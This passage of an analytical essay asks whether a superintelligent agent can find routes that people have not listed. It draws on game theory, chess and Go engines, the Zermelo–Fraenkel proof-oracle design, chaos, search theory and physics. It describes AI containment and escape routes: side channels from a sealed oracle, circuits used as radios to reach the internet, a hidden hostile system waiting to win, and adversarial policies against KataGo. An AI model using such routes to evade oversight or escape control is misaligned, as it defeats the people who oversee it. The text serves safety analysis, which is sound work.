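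A related choice of probabilities lets Xenia set Yusuf's score. If she cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 after the four outcomes, he averages exactly 2 points whatever he does. Press and Dyson named the whole family zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant in their algebra that equals zero.

Press discovered this by accident. He had written a program to search for stable pairs of strategies, and it kept crashing, each time at a different point. He noticed that all the points lay on a single plane. The program had assumed that a player's strategy always affects his own score, and at those points the assumption is false. He showed the results to Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. In their comment on the paper, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, said that people already knew how to set an opponent's payoff, but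 not that a player could enforce a linear relation between the two scores.

The case is strong evidence that strategies can be surprising even when a game's rules are fully known. Four payoffs define each round, and experts had studied the game for sixty years, yet almost all of them had missed a strategy that anyone can verify with school algebra. Finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence, only a good mathematician and a computer search that failed in an informative way.

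The strategy is also less powerful than it sounds. If two players each demand twice the other's surplus, both demands can be met only when both surpluses are zero, so each player earns 1 point a round. This matters in a population where successful strategies spread and meet copies of themselves. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that such strategies are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identifies a generous subset that forgives defectors and does well in all but the smallest populations. Dyson remarked that in a tournament run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, the extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches but had a high total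 score.

People have still not fully worked out the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that yet performs well across the different kinds of tournament.

### Whether people can understand the surprise afterwards

Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an example of strong uncontainability, since a reader who sees the strategy needs only a few minutes to follow the proof that it works. Yusuf could also work out her strategy during a match. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that repeated play gives each player enough data to estimate the other's strategy statistically. He would then face a choice like the one in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts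 or leaves both with nothing. He could take his 2.25 points, or defect until she offers better terms.

Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn from a much stronger player in a harder game. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by learning only from games against itself. They suggest that superhuman ability may come from sheer computing power, from a new way of reasoning over familiar knowledge, or from knowledge that people don't have. They looked for the last two.

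The researchers assumed that AlphaZero's neural network represents a concept, such as a reason for a certain plan, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. For each candidate concept, they looked for the direction with the fewest non-zero components that separated the relevant positions or sequences of moves. They kept a concept only if it contained information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system that lacked it could learn and use it. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers.

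Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, all did better on puzzles after studying AlphaZero's choices in example positions. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to the back rank to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. The grandmasters' comments indicated that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues conjecture that human players learn early to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero doesn't have these habits.

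This is good evidence that humans can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but not that they can learn all of it. The sample was four top players, and a club player might have learned much less from the same examples. The researchers also kept only concepts that had already proved teachable to a machine, and their method can miss any concept that the network does not store as a single direction.

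Chess endings show how far understanding of a game can lag behind knowledge of its rules. Among positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have found one in which a player can force checkmate, but only after 549 moves, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No person can solve that position, and chess programs can't play it correctly without stored tables of solved positions. Someone who knew every rule would see no evident reason for the first moves of the winning line and would not recognise them as part of a solution.

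A similar gap between checking and understanding troubled some mathematicians in 1976, when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map. The gap is wider for the checkers proof, because its 10¹⁴ steps are too many for anyone to read.

People who know all the rules can still be baffled by a strategy, much as the 10th-century householder is. But not knowing the rules can also take away the means of checking the strategy. A player who doubts the 549-move win can have a computer check it from rules he already accepts. The householder can't do the same, because the rules he accepts are wrong about heat.

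### Limits on the stronger player

Even when the rules are completely known, a weaker player can surprise a stronger one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It steered KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help.

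A 2024 follow-up by Tseng and colleagues, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. The defenders knew all the rules and the general type of attack, yet could not rule out the next version of it.

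The strongest chess programs also have weak spots. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a problem in which Stockfish recommended a line that won a couple of pawns. The opponent could reply with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the side with more material cannot break down, so the line was a draw. The engine detected the draw only when the writer stepped through the moves one by one. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, does no better on such positions.

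Both cases complicate the idea of a "stronger agent." KataGo is stronger than Wang's program against nearly every opponent, but weaker when the two play each other. We therefore can't predict from a ranking of agents by their general results which agent will surprise another.

The other limit comes from resources. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, a casual player, played against Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed at the start. titotal's estimated rating was about 1100, and the engine's was 3549. A master has about 2200. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

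| Pieces missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Lost one game of ten |
| Two bishops | Won two games, lost two |
| Rook | About 20 games before a first draw, about 30 more before a first win |
| Knight | Lost every game of a few |

Playing Stockfish with a queen's advantage, titotal planned to avoid gross errors and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Each exchange made the remaining advantage proportionally larger and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. Stockfish still found tricks that titotal did not foresee, but titotal won. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* reports another win against Stockfish at the same handicap.

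These results record how one engine fared against one amateur. Unlike the bound for checkers, they do not show that no possible player could have won with those pieces. Stockfish looks for the best move against the best reply, and titotal suggests that a human grandmaster might do better at long odds by choosing positions that a weak opponent would find confusing. Extra material is also useless to a player who cannot use it to win. As a child, titotal used to lose to their father, a strong player, even though he started without his queen.

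titotal draws the moral that for any task there is some disadvantage in resources that intelligence can't make up, and that a conflict between people and a rogue AI system might be lopsided in this way if people caught it early. Readers of the essay objected to that last condition. A hostile system would have every reason to hide until it was sure of winning, one wrote, and detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. titotal had already conceded part of the point, saying that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a far greater number of possible strategies all favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Stockfish had none of these to draw on. It had only legal moves with the pieces that remained.

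### The board and the match

An actual game of chess takes place between two people in a room, and the rules of chess describe very little of what can happen there. Arbital lists ways to win a real match that would not occur to anyone studying the board:

- choose a move that is likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy him, or try to cause a lapse of memory
- bribe him with candy or with an offer to let him win future games, or bribe the referees with money
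- drug him or shoot him
- switch the pieces while he is looking elsewhere, or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated
- make a badly designed circuit behave as a radio, reach a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the internet that rearranges the world so that the game looks won
- get whatever the victory was supposed to bring by some entirely different path

The checkers proof doesn't protect against any of these, because it guarantees only that its strategy will not lose on the board. Someone can still unplug the computer. The same holds for tic-tac-toe, a simpler game. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns its transistors into a transmitter, escapes onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

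*Rich domain*, the page with Yudkowsky's two-part definition, sketches a spectrum of increasing richness that begins with logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and logical Go, followed by real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. On this ordering, tic-tac-toe played in the real world has more strategic possibilities than Go played purely by its formal rules.

Most of Arbital's routes rely on well-known facts, such as that people accept bribes and that bullets kill, rather than on unknown laws. Whoever described chess left these routes out of the rules on purpose, and a tournament organiser who thinks about cheating can put many of them back. In the terms used for kinds of ignorance, they are omitted actions. Someone who treats the rules of chess as a full account of the match is making the closed-world assumption where it isn't justified.

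The radio is a partial exception. It relies on known physics, but on a consequence that a circuit's designer might never have considered. Something similar happened in an experiment where evolved circuits picked up stray radio signals. The rearranged universe at the end of the same item, however, requires technology that nobody has built, and its inclusion in the list is not evidence that it is possible.

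A route can also exist without being available to an agent. A chess engine that searches only legal moves has no representation of candy or referees, so when Stockfish was losing to titotal it did not look for a bribe. The list becomes relevant when the agent's options and knowledge extend beyond the board.

### An agent that may only output proofs

To limit the routes available to an AI system, some researchers have considered building an oracle, a system that only answers questions and whose options are so restricted that it faces a narrow domain. According to Arbital, the difficulty is that people have to make the domain narrow from the system's point of view, and also know that they have done so well enough to proceed.

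The extreme case is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle. Its design came from an imagined conversation in which one person keeps proposing safer question-answering systems and another keeps finding gaps. For example, a sealed computer on the Moon still emits radio waves that depend on the currents inside it. An answer of only a few bits can carry extra information in its timing. Even if people fix the timing and ask only which of two policies is better, a hostile system can choose the one that suits it.

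In the final design, people choose a mathematical statement in advance. The oracle tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and passes its attempt to a separate program, the verifier. The verifier checks whether each line follows from earlier lines or from the axioms by fixed rules, and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. A thermite charge then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever reads the proof.

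People using this arrangement don't need to foresee how the oracle will reason. Even if it finds an argument that no mathematician would have found, the verifier can check it as easily as an ordinary one. A false statement cannot get a 1 as long as the axioms are sound and the verifier works as intended. Nearly all the influence the oracle has through the intended channel is its ability to withhold a proof. A 0 might therefore mean that no proof exists, that the oracle failed to find one, or that it did not try.

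The guarantee covers only the logical part. The oracle still runs on hardware that draws power and gives off heat, and the verifier is a program that may have faults. *Rich domain* advises designers to assume that a smarter agent could exploit the smallest loophole in their reasoning, and to note every point where they rely on its options being narrow. For the proof oracle that list is short, but it includes the hardware and the verifier.

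This design limits the oracle's usefulness. Its imagined critic accepts that the complete system might work but complains that nobody can save the world with it. A defender could answer that it might advance mathematics by more than people would manage in two hundred years. The critic replies that most of the work in his own field is finding the right theorems to prove, and that he rarely has a precise statement and only needs to know whether it is true. The obvious improvement is to let the oracle suggest theorems as well, but people would then have to read its suggestions and decide which to act on. A verifier can confirm only that a suggested theorem follows from the axioms, not that anyone should build the machine it describes.

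## What must be added before ignorance implies discovery

A team that built a machine from one of the oracle's theorems would be acting in the physical world, whose rules nobody fully knows. The argument from unknown rules is meant for such settings. Its short form is that we do not know all the rules of the domain, so a stronger agent will find a route we have not listed.

The conclusion does not follow. Human ignorance is a fact about people, and it gives the agent no knowledge. If a law appears in no book and no experimental record, an AI system trained on books and records has not read about it either. To reach the conclusion, we have to add that at least one unlisted route meets five conditions:

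- Relevance: a rule that we do not know bears on the agent's goal.
- Reach: the agent's actions can make use of the rule.
- Learnability: the agent can learn the rule from data it can get.
- Searchability: the agent can find the route with feasible effort.
- Advantage: the route is better than the known ones, and no bound or opponent blocks it.

The law relating the pressure of a gas to its temperature was relevant to cooling the 10th-century house. A patient builder could have learned part of it by squeezing air in a closed tube and noticing that the air grew warm. But he could not have used it to cool the house, because he had no pumps or seals that could hold a refrigerant under pressure.

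A game with complete rules meets several of the conditions automatically. AlphaGo had the rules of Go from the start, and they allowed it to play move 37. It only had to find the move, and the move had to be better than the alternatives. Surprises in games are therefore weak evidence about domains where an agent must also learn the rules and acquire the means to use them.

### Rules that do not matter or cannot be used

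Biologists do not fully understand how migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. A burglar who worked it out would be no closer to opening a safe, because the unknown rule has no bearing on his goal.

It is harder to say in advance that a gap in our knowledge is irrelevant to every goal. Yudkowsky notes in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them. Someone listing useless mathematics in 1860 might well have included them. Arbital's claim that most things in the real world affect many others also makes the requirement of relevance easier to meet, at least in the weak sense that some influence exists.

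But a weak influence may give an agent no control, as in Arbital's example of the pebble that pulls on the Moon. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon at about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second per second. Raising the pebble by ten metres changes that acceleration by about one part in twenty million, and the Earth's slight recoil in the opposite direction cancels nearly all of the change. Every other loose object on Earth exerts a similar pull.

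We have known the law of gravity for centuries, but knowing it does not help anyone move the Moon with a pebble. An agent that discovered an unknown law could likewise be unable to make its effect large or precise enough to use.

### Learning a rule from little data

Some rules can be detected only through particular experiments. Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers tested this by photographing stars during a solar eclipse. An agent in a sealed room, with no telescope and no records of other people's observations, could not check the prediction, however clever it was.

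*That Alien Message* argues that a sufficiently able mind needs much less data than we suppose. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. One day stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every second. After about a month and a half, astronomers have recorded the changes as 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell.

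After years of work, two theories remain. The grid may be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a simple rule. A second grid arrives ten years after the first. It fits small motions in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicts. The third grid forces physicists to make major changes to their equations.

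Much later, the people conclude that they live in a simulation run by slow and not very bright aliens. They work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and trick one of them into mixing vials that arrive in the post, which produces the first of a series of tiny machines. Between the first conversation and the machines, half a billion years pass for the people and three days for the aliens.

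Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts the theoretical limit that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit is generous, since twenty perfectly informative bits could single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses, and a one-megabyte photograph contains eight million bits.

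titotal, who is a computational physicist, replied that a few frames fit far too many theories. The apple accelerates downwards, but that would also happen if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, if the ground exerted a constant force on everything, or if objects had some unseen property like electric charge. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the observer has to suppose that there is an object out of view about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly approach each other, which counts against the idea that masses attract.

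Watching more apples would not settle the matter. titotal estimates that the gravitational force between two apples half a metre apart is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in 1798, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal thinks nobody runs such an experiment by accident. The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is subtler still, and includes a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

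titotal had also chosen the two pictures in the essay with care. The apple and the grass were computer graphics, and neither program included Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity, so no one could have deduced either law from them.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less about the theoretical limit than they first seem to. Yudkowsky adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation, and titotal argues that the frames have almost no correlation with the facts that distinguish one theory of gravity from another.

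A defender of the story can reply that general relativity only has to be on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses. A mind that had explored geometry thoroughly might find Einstein's equations as natural as Newton's, and so think of them early. This may be true, but it does not establish learnability. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations of gravity without deducing them, and that the knowledge matters only if someone can use it to achieve something. An agent with ten thousand hypotheses it has not ruled out cannot yet rely on one of them to build a machine. It is still better off than an agent that never thought of the right one, because it knows which experiments are worth running.

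The plot of *That Alien Message* also depends on more data than its moral suggests. The people need the second grid to decide between their theories. Once they are on the alien internet, they read a handful of physics papers and learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. They also have an enormous amount of time. A reader commenting on *That Alien Message—The Animation*, a 2024 film version, objects that people will collectively have more computing resources than an AI system until it has taken over part of the world, so it is misleading to imagine the system having thousands of years to run experiments.

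titotal grants that a real AI system would have far more than a few frames to work with, and that it could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. The criticism therefore applies to an agent that has poor data and no way to collect more. Whether an agent can learn an unknown rule depends on its instruments and on other people's records as well as on its intelligence.

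### Searching without a slope to follow

An agent that has learned a rule still has to find a sequence of actions that exploits it. This may be infeasible when only one solution works and all the others fail equally, as with the safe that gives no sign when a digit is right. A twelve-digit combination has a trillion possible settings. If all are equally likely, a burglar who never repeats a setting needs about half a trillion tries on average, regardless of the order in which he tries them.

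Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a much more general result. They consider a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of costs. A problem, *f*, assigns a cost to each solution. A search algorithm, *a*, tries one solution at a time and chooses the next from what it has seen so far. After *m* different tries, it has a list *d* of the costs it found. For any two algorithms and any list *d*, adding up over every possible problem gives:

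Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

If every possible problem counts equally, all search algorithms have the same average performance. An algorithm that always moves towards better solutions does no better than random search or an algorithm that moves towards worse ones.

Suppose, for example, that there are three boxes, and each may or may not contain a coin, which gives eight possible arrangements. A searcher opens the first box and finds a coin, so four arrangements remain. The second box has a coin in two of them, and so does the third. The same would be true if the first box had been empty. The contents of the first box therefore don't help the searcher decide where to look next, and every method of choosing the next box does equally well on average.

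The result depends on giving equal weight to every possible problem. In most of those problems, neighbouring solutions have unrelated costs, so there is no pattern to find. But the problems people face have a great deal of pattern. For example, a slightly longer bridge usually needs slightly more steel. Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is likely to meet, which they present as consistent with the success of many search methods in practice. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they add that the theorems highlight the need to use knowledge of the particular problem to do better than chance.

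The theorem shows that one agent can search better than another only if its methods better match the structure of the problem. An agent could still be generally better than another at the problems that arise in our world. But if a route depends on a rule that nobody knows, the agent may not have that match until it has learned the rule, or at least some regularity that the rule produces.

The theorem is also only about the number of different solutions tried, not the time taken. A person spending ten seconds on each setting of the safe would need more than a hundred thousand years on average, while a machine trying a million settings a second would need about six days. Speed can therefore make a hopeless search feasible without any insight, provided the safe allows attempts at that rate.

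### Routes that bring no gain

A fair lottery with six numbers drawn from 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets. An agent that knew things about the motion of the balls that no physicist knows would still have no better chance of winning than someone who picked a ticket at random, because nothing a buyer can learn before the draw favours one ticket over another. The agent might raise its expected winnings a little, though not its chance of winning, by choosing numbers that few other people pick, since winners share the jackpot.

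A real gambling device may not be fair in this sense. In 1961 the mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer that estimated where a roulette ball would land from the speeds of the ball and the wheel. For the lottery to serve as a bound, its organisers must prevent buyers from taking such measurements and anyone from tampering with the draw.

Opponents can also remove the advantage of a route that works. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that markets are anti-inductive. Traders have an incentive to find and trade on patterns in prices, so a profitable pattern tends to disappear as more people use it. An agent that finds such a pattern may profit from it only briefly.

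### Chaos and control

An agent that knows every relevant rule may still lack the facts it needs to apply them. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses an idealised pinball table to argue that this limits even an arbitrarily intelligent player. Three disks of radius *R* stand at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. The ball moves without friction, and simple geometry determines how it bounces.

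Suppose a player knows the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance *u*. If the path shifts sideways by *u*, the point where the ball strikes a disk of radius *R* moves around the disk by an angle of at least *u*/*R*. The ball's direction after the bounce then changes by at least twice that angle. After the ball crosses a gap of length *L*, the two possible paths are at least 2*Lu*/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5 when *R* is 2 centimetres and *L* is 5 centimetres.

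An uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over twelve bounces, reaching 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better equipment helps only a little, because predicting one more bounce requires five times the precision. At the scale of atoms, quantum mechanics rules out further improvement.

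Systems with this kind of sensitivity to small differences are called chaotic, and the weather is the usual example. AI Impacts puts the limit of useful weather forecasts at about ten days. It uses chaos to reject stories in which a confined AI system says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice, which affects the next person the operator meets, and so on through a chain of events that no human could follow. The chain ends with somebody building the factories that were the system's goal. At some point, the system would have to predict something unpredictable. This is a good objection to that kind of plan, though AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's views depend on such plans.

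Heninger concludes more broadly that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. His own description of professional pinball is evidence against this. Experts catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers, so they mostly keep it out of the chaotic region. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

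Gwern argues in the same discussion that predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. An agent that can observe a system and correct it quickly enough needs only crude predictions and weak interventions. For example, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems keep it in place. An upside-down pendulum will stay upright without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

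Other plans for getting a high pinball score don't require forecasting the ball's path beyond the twelfth bounce, where it becomes unpredictable. Someone could pay a professional to play, move the ball with a magnet, open the back of the machine and change its settings, or fake a photograph of the score.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also imply that people cannot achieve much, which is false. The argument assumes that the world is full of unpredictable systems and that every plan depends on predicting them. To show that a superintelligence could not do far better than us, a critic would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering chaotic systems.

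It is fair to ask someone who claims to have a bound to prove that no route exists. But a critic's failure to prove this does not show that a route exists. According to the essay, there is no principled reason to assume that little regularity is left for an agent to discover. This is an argument for keeping an open mind about how much is left.

Chaos also makes an agent's success at control depend more heavily on how well it can observe and act on the system. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that steering it would require adjusting their actions every day as the uncertainty grew. An agent with fast sensors and continuous access could do something comparable in many systems, but an agent that can send only one message and learns nothing about its effects could not.

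Another reader of the pinball essay extended the argument from physical precision to knowledge. In an example whose figures the reader admitted inventing, published research puts the chance that spinach causes some illness at between 30 and 70 per cent. The reader suggested that a superintelligence might narrow the range to between 56 and 68 per cent by reading everything people had written and studying grocery receipts alongside medical records, but could not do better without new measurements.

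Gwern replied that nobody knows where such limits lie. The program MuZero cannot predict with certainty who will win a game between two professional Go players, but it learned to play far better than they do. The limit on Go was well above the level needed to beat professionals. Both points are reasonable, and only evidence from a particular domain can show which matters more there.

### Portfolios built on estimates

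In investment, researchers have measured how far limited data hold back a more sophisticated method. Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how investors should divide money among risky assets if they care only about the average return and its variance. The calculation needs the true average return of each asset, its volatility (how much the return typically varies) and the correlations between assets. Nobody knows these figures, so investors estimate them from past prices.

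DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models with the simple rule of putting an equal share of the money into each of the N available assets. They used seven sets of market data and judged each method on returns from after the period used for its estimates. They also used three measures:

- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the volatility.
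- The certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return that the investor would consider just as good.
- Turnover is the amount of trading that the method requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares on any of these measures. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), explains why with an extreme example. Two assets both have a true average return of 8 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best division is half in each. Now suppose that the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's average return at 9 per cent. With equal volatilities, the optimal shares are in proportion to each asset's estimated return minus 0.99 times the other's:

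first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These numbers add up to 0.17. Dividing each by that total gives shares of 635 per cent and −535 per cent. For every £100 of wealth, the investor sells £535 of the second asset without owning it and puts £635 into the first. The true expected return of this portfolio is still 8 per cent, but its volatility is about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for an even split. An error of one percentage point has led the investor to take a large and pointless risk, while someone who never made an estimate would have chosen the best division.

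More data would eventually reverse the result. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the basic optimising model needs about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. According to the draft, investors usually use 60 or 120 months. It finds that the models are most likely to beat equal shares when the data series is long, there are few assets, and the truly optimal portfolio is much better than equal shares. Errors in estimating average returns do much more harm than errors in estimating how assets move together.

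The models in this study are methods rather than agents. A capable investor could read the study and choose equal shares too, and so do no worse than the simple rule, but with ten years of prices might have no reliable way to do better. The investor could also look for other data, such as the companies' accounts. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal shares only as a benchmark and do not recommend them as a strategy. Their results show that where rules and parameters are uncertain, a more sophisticated calculation can give worse results than a crude one if it uses estimates as if they were exact.

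### How the conditions combine

A simple probability model shows how much the conclusion depends on the conditions. Suppose that there are N candidate routes that nobody has listed, where N now stands for routes rather than assets, and that each has a probability *q* of meeting all five conditions, independently of the others. The chance that a given route fails is 1 − *q*, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − *q*)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

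1 − (1 − *q*)^N

If the five conditions are also independent of one another and each has the same probability *p*, then *q* = *p*⁵.

| Probability of each condition (*p*) | Probability that one route meets all five (*q*) | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.00243 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.27 | 0.96 | nearly 1 |

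With 100 candidates, the chance of success is about 0.96 if each condition has a probability of one half, and about 0.001 if each has a probability of one in ten. Two people could therefore agree that we do not know all the rules, and on the number of candidates, but reach opposite conclusions about discovery because they assign different probabilities to the conditions.

The model also explains the argument's appeal. The agent needs only one route to work, so even a small *q* gives a high probability of success if there are enough candidates. Someone who expects a superintelligence to consider millions of candidates will not be persuaded by doubts about any one of them.

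Now suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that a single bound blocks every route, and that the advantage condition covers only obstacles particular to one route. The chance of success with 100 candidates halves in both cases, from 0.96 to 0.48 and from 0.001 to 0.0005. More importantly, no number of candidates can raise it above 0.5.

Independence between routes is doubtful for the same reason. Many routes may depend on the same unknown law, instrument or network access, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that all 100 routes depend on one experiment, which the agent has a probability of 0.5 of being able to run, and that each of the other four conditions has an independent probability of 0.5 for each route. The average number of working routes is still about three, because the agent has about six on average if it can run the experiment and none if it can't. But the chance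 of at least one working route falls from 0.96 to 0.50.

The conditions on a single route are not independent either. An agent that can act on something can often experiment on it too, so reach makes learnability more likely and raises *q*. But people have already listed many of the easiest routes, and the ones they missed may be harder to find. A more capable agent may also consider more candidates and have a better chance of learning the rules behind each, so N and *q* depend on the agent as well as the domain. Nobody can count routes that nobody has thought of, so the value of N is as much a guess as the probability that the guard assigned to his tunnel.

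If many unlisted routes share a requirement, such as access to one laboratory, the people who control that access can make all of those routes less likely to succeed without knowing what any of them is.

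## Physics: known laws, unknown consequences

People know more of the rules in physics than in most other domains, but not all of them. Nobody has a complete theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, and nobody knows what dark matter is. An agent could use these gaps only if the missing laws affect something it can build or move.

### Carroll's argument about everyday matter

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the missing laws make no such difference in everyday conditions, because we already know all the laws that govern the particles and forces of ordinary life. These laws make up the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is weak, as in the solar system.

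The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which describes what happens below a certain energy even if no one knows what happens above it. Undiscovered heavy particles, or some unknown structure of space, would affect low-energy events only through corrections that shrink as the energy falls. The limit of an effective theory is stated as an energy per particle. Newton's law of gravity had no such stated limit, and before further tests it might have failed for strong gravity, weak gravity or fast objects.

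Accelerators have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts, and nuclear reactions in the Sun involve 10⁸ electronvolts or less. Carroll sets the upper limit for energies in everyday life at 10⁹ electronvolts, a hundredth of the tested energy.

New particles could still exist below that limit, but to affect everyday objects they would have to interact with ordinary matter. By a principle called crossing symmetry, if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then a collision between an electron and its antiparticle can create the unknown particle, at a related rate. Physicists looked for such particles at the Large Electron–Positron Collider by measuring how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, because it would decay faster if it could decay into unknown particles. The result corresponded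 to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and three were already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle with less than half the mass of the Z boson interacts with matter as strongly as a neutrino does. Even neutrinos interact so rarely that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

Particles too heavy for accelerators to produce could have escaped detection, but astronomical limits on dark matter allow at most about three per litre of space near us. Experiments rule out new forces that could move everyday objects. Any unknown force with a range of a millimetre or more must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. One with a range of a micrometre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

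Carroll suggests that the pion, found in 1947, was the last discovery in fundamental physics to have a technological use. Since then, inventors have found better ways to manipulate particles and forces that were already known.

Carroll lists some ways he could be wrong. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produces it and a cantaloupe does not. The outcomes of quantum measurements might be less random than they appear, or the world might not be entirely physical. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) had already criticised his earlier claim that a non-physical mind acting on matter would overthrow modern physics. In 1983, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubted that laws cover every case. She wrote, "What happens on most occasions is dictated by no law at all," in a passage that *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014)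 reproduces.

None of these objections identifies a new force that an agent could use. A more practical objection is that an advanced agent could build its own accelerators, so it need not stay within everyday conditions. Carroll replies that the particles still to be discovered either decay almost at once or interact too weakly to be manipulated usefully. He finds it "hard to imagine" applications for them. Believers in unforeseeable strategies will answer that people in the 10th century found air conditioning hard to imagine too. But Carroll's argument also rests on measurements, and a particle that passes through matter almost without effect is almost useless to an inventor.

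Carroll's argument gives good reason to doubt that a machine made of ordinary matter could depend on an undiscovered fundamental law, but we can't use it to work out what such machines can do. He says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the higher levels, such as psychology and economics.

### Consequences that nobody can calculate in general

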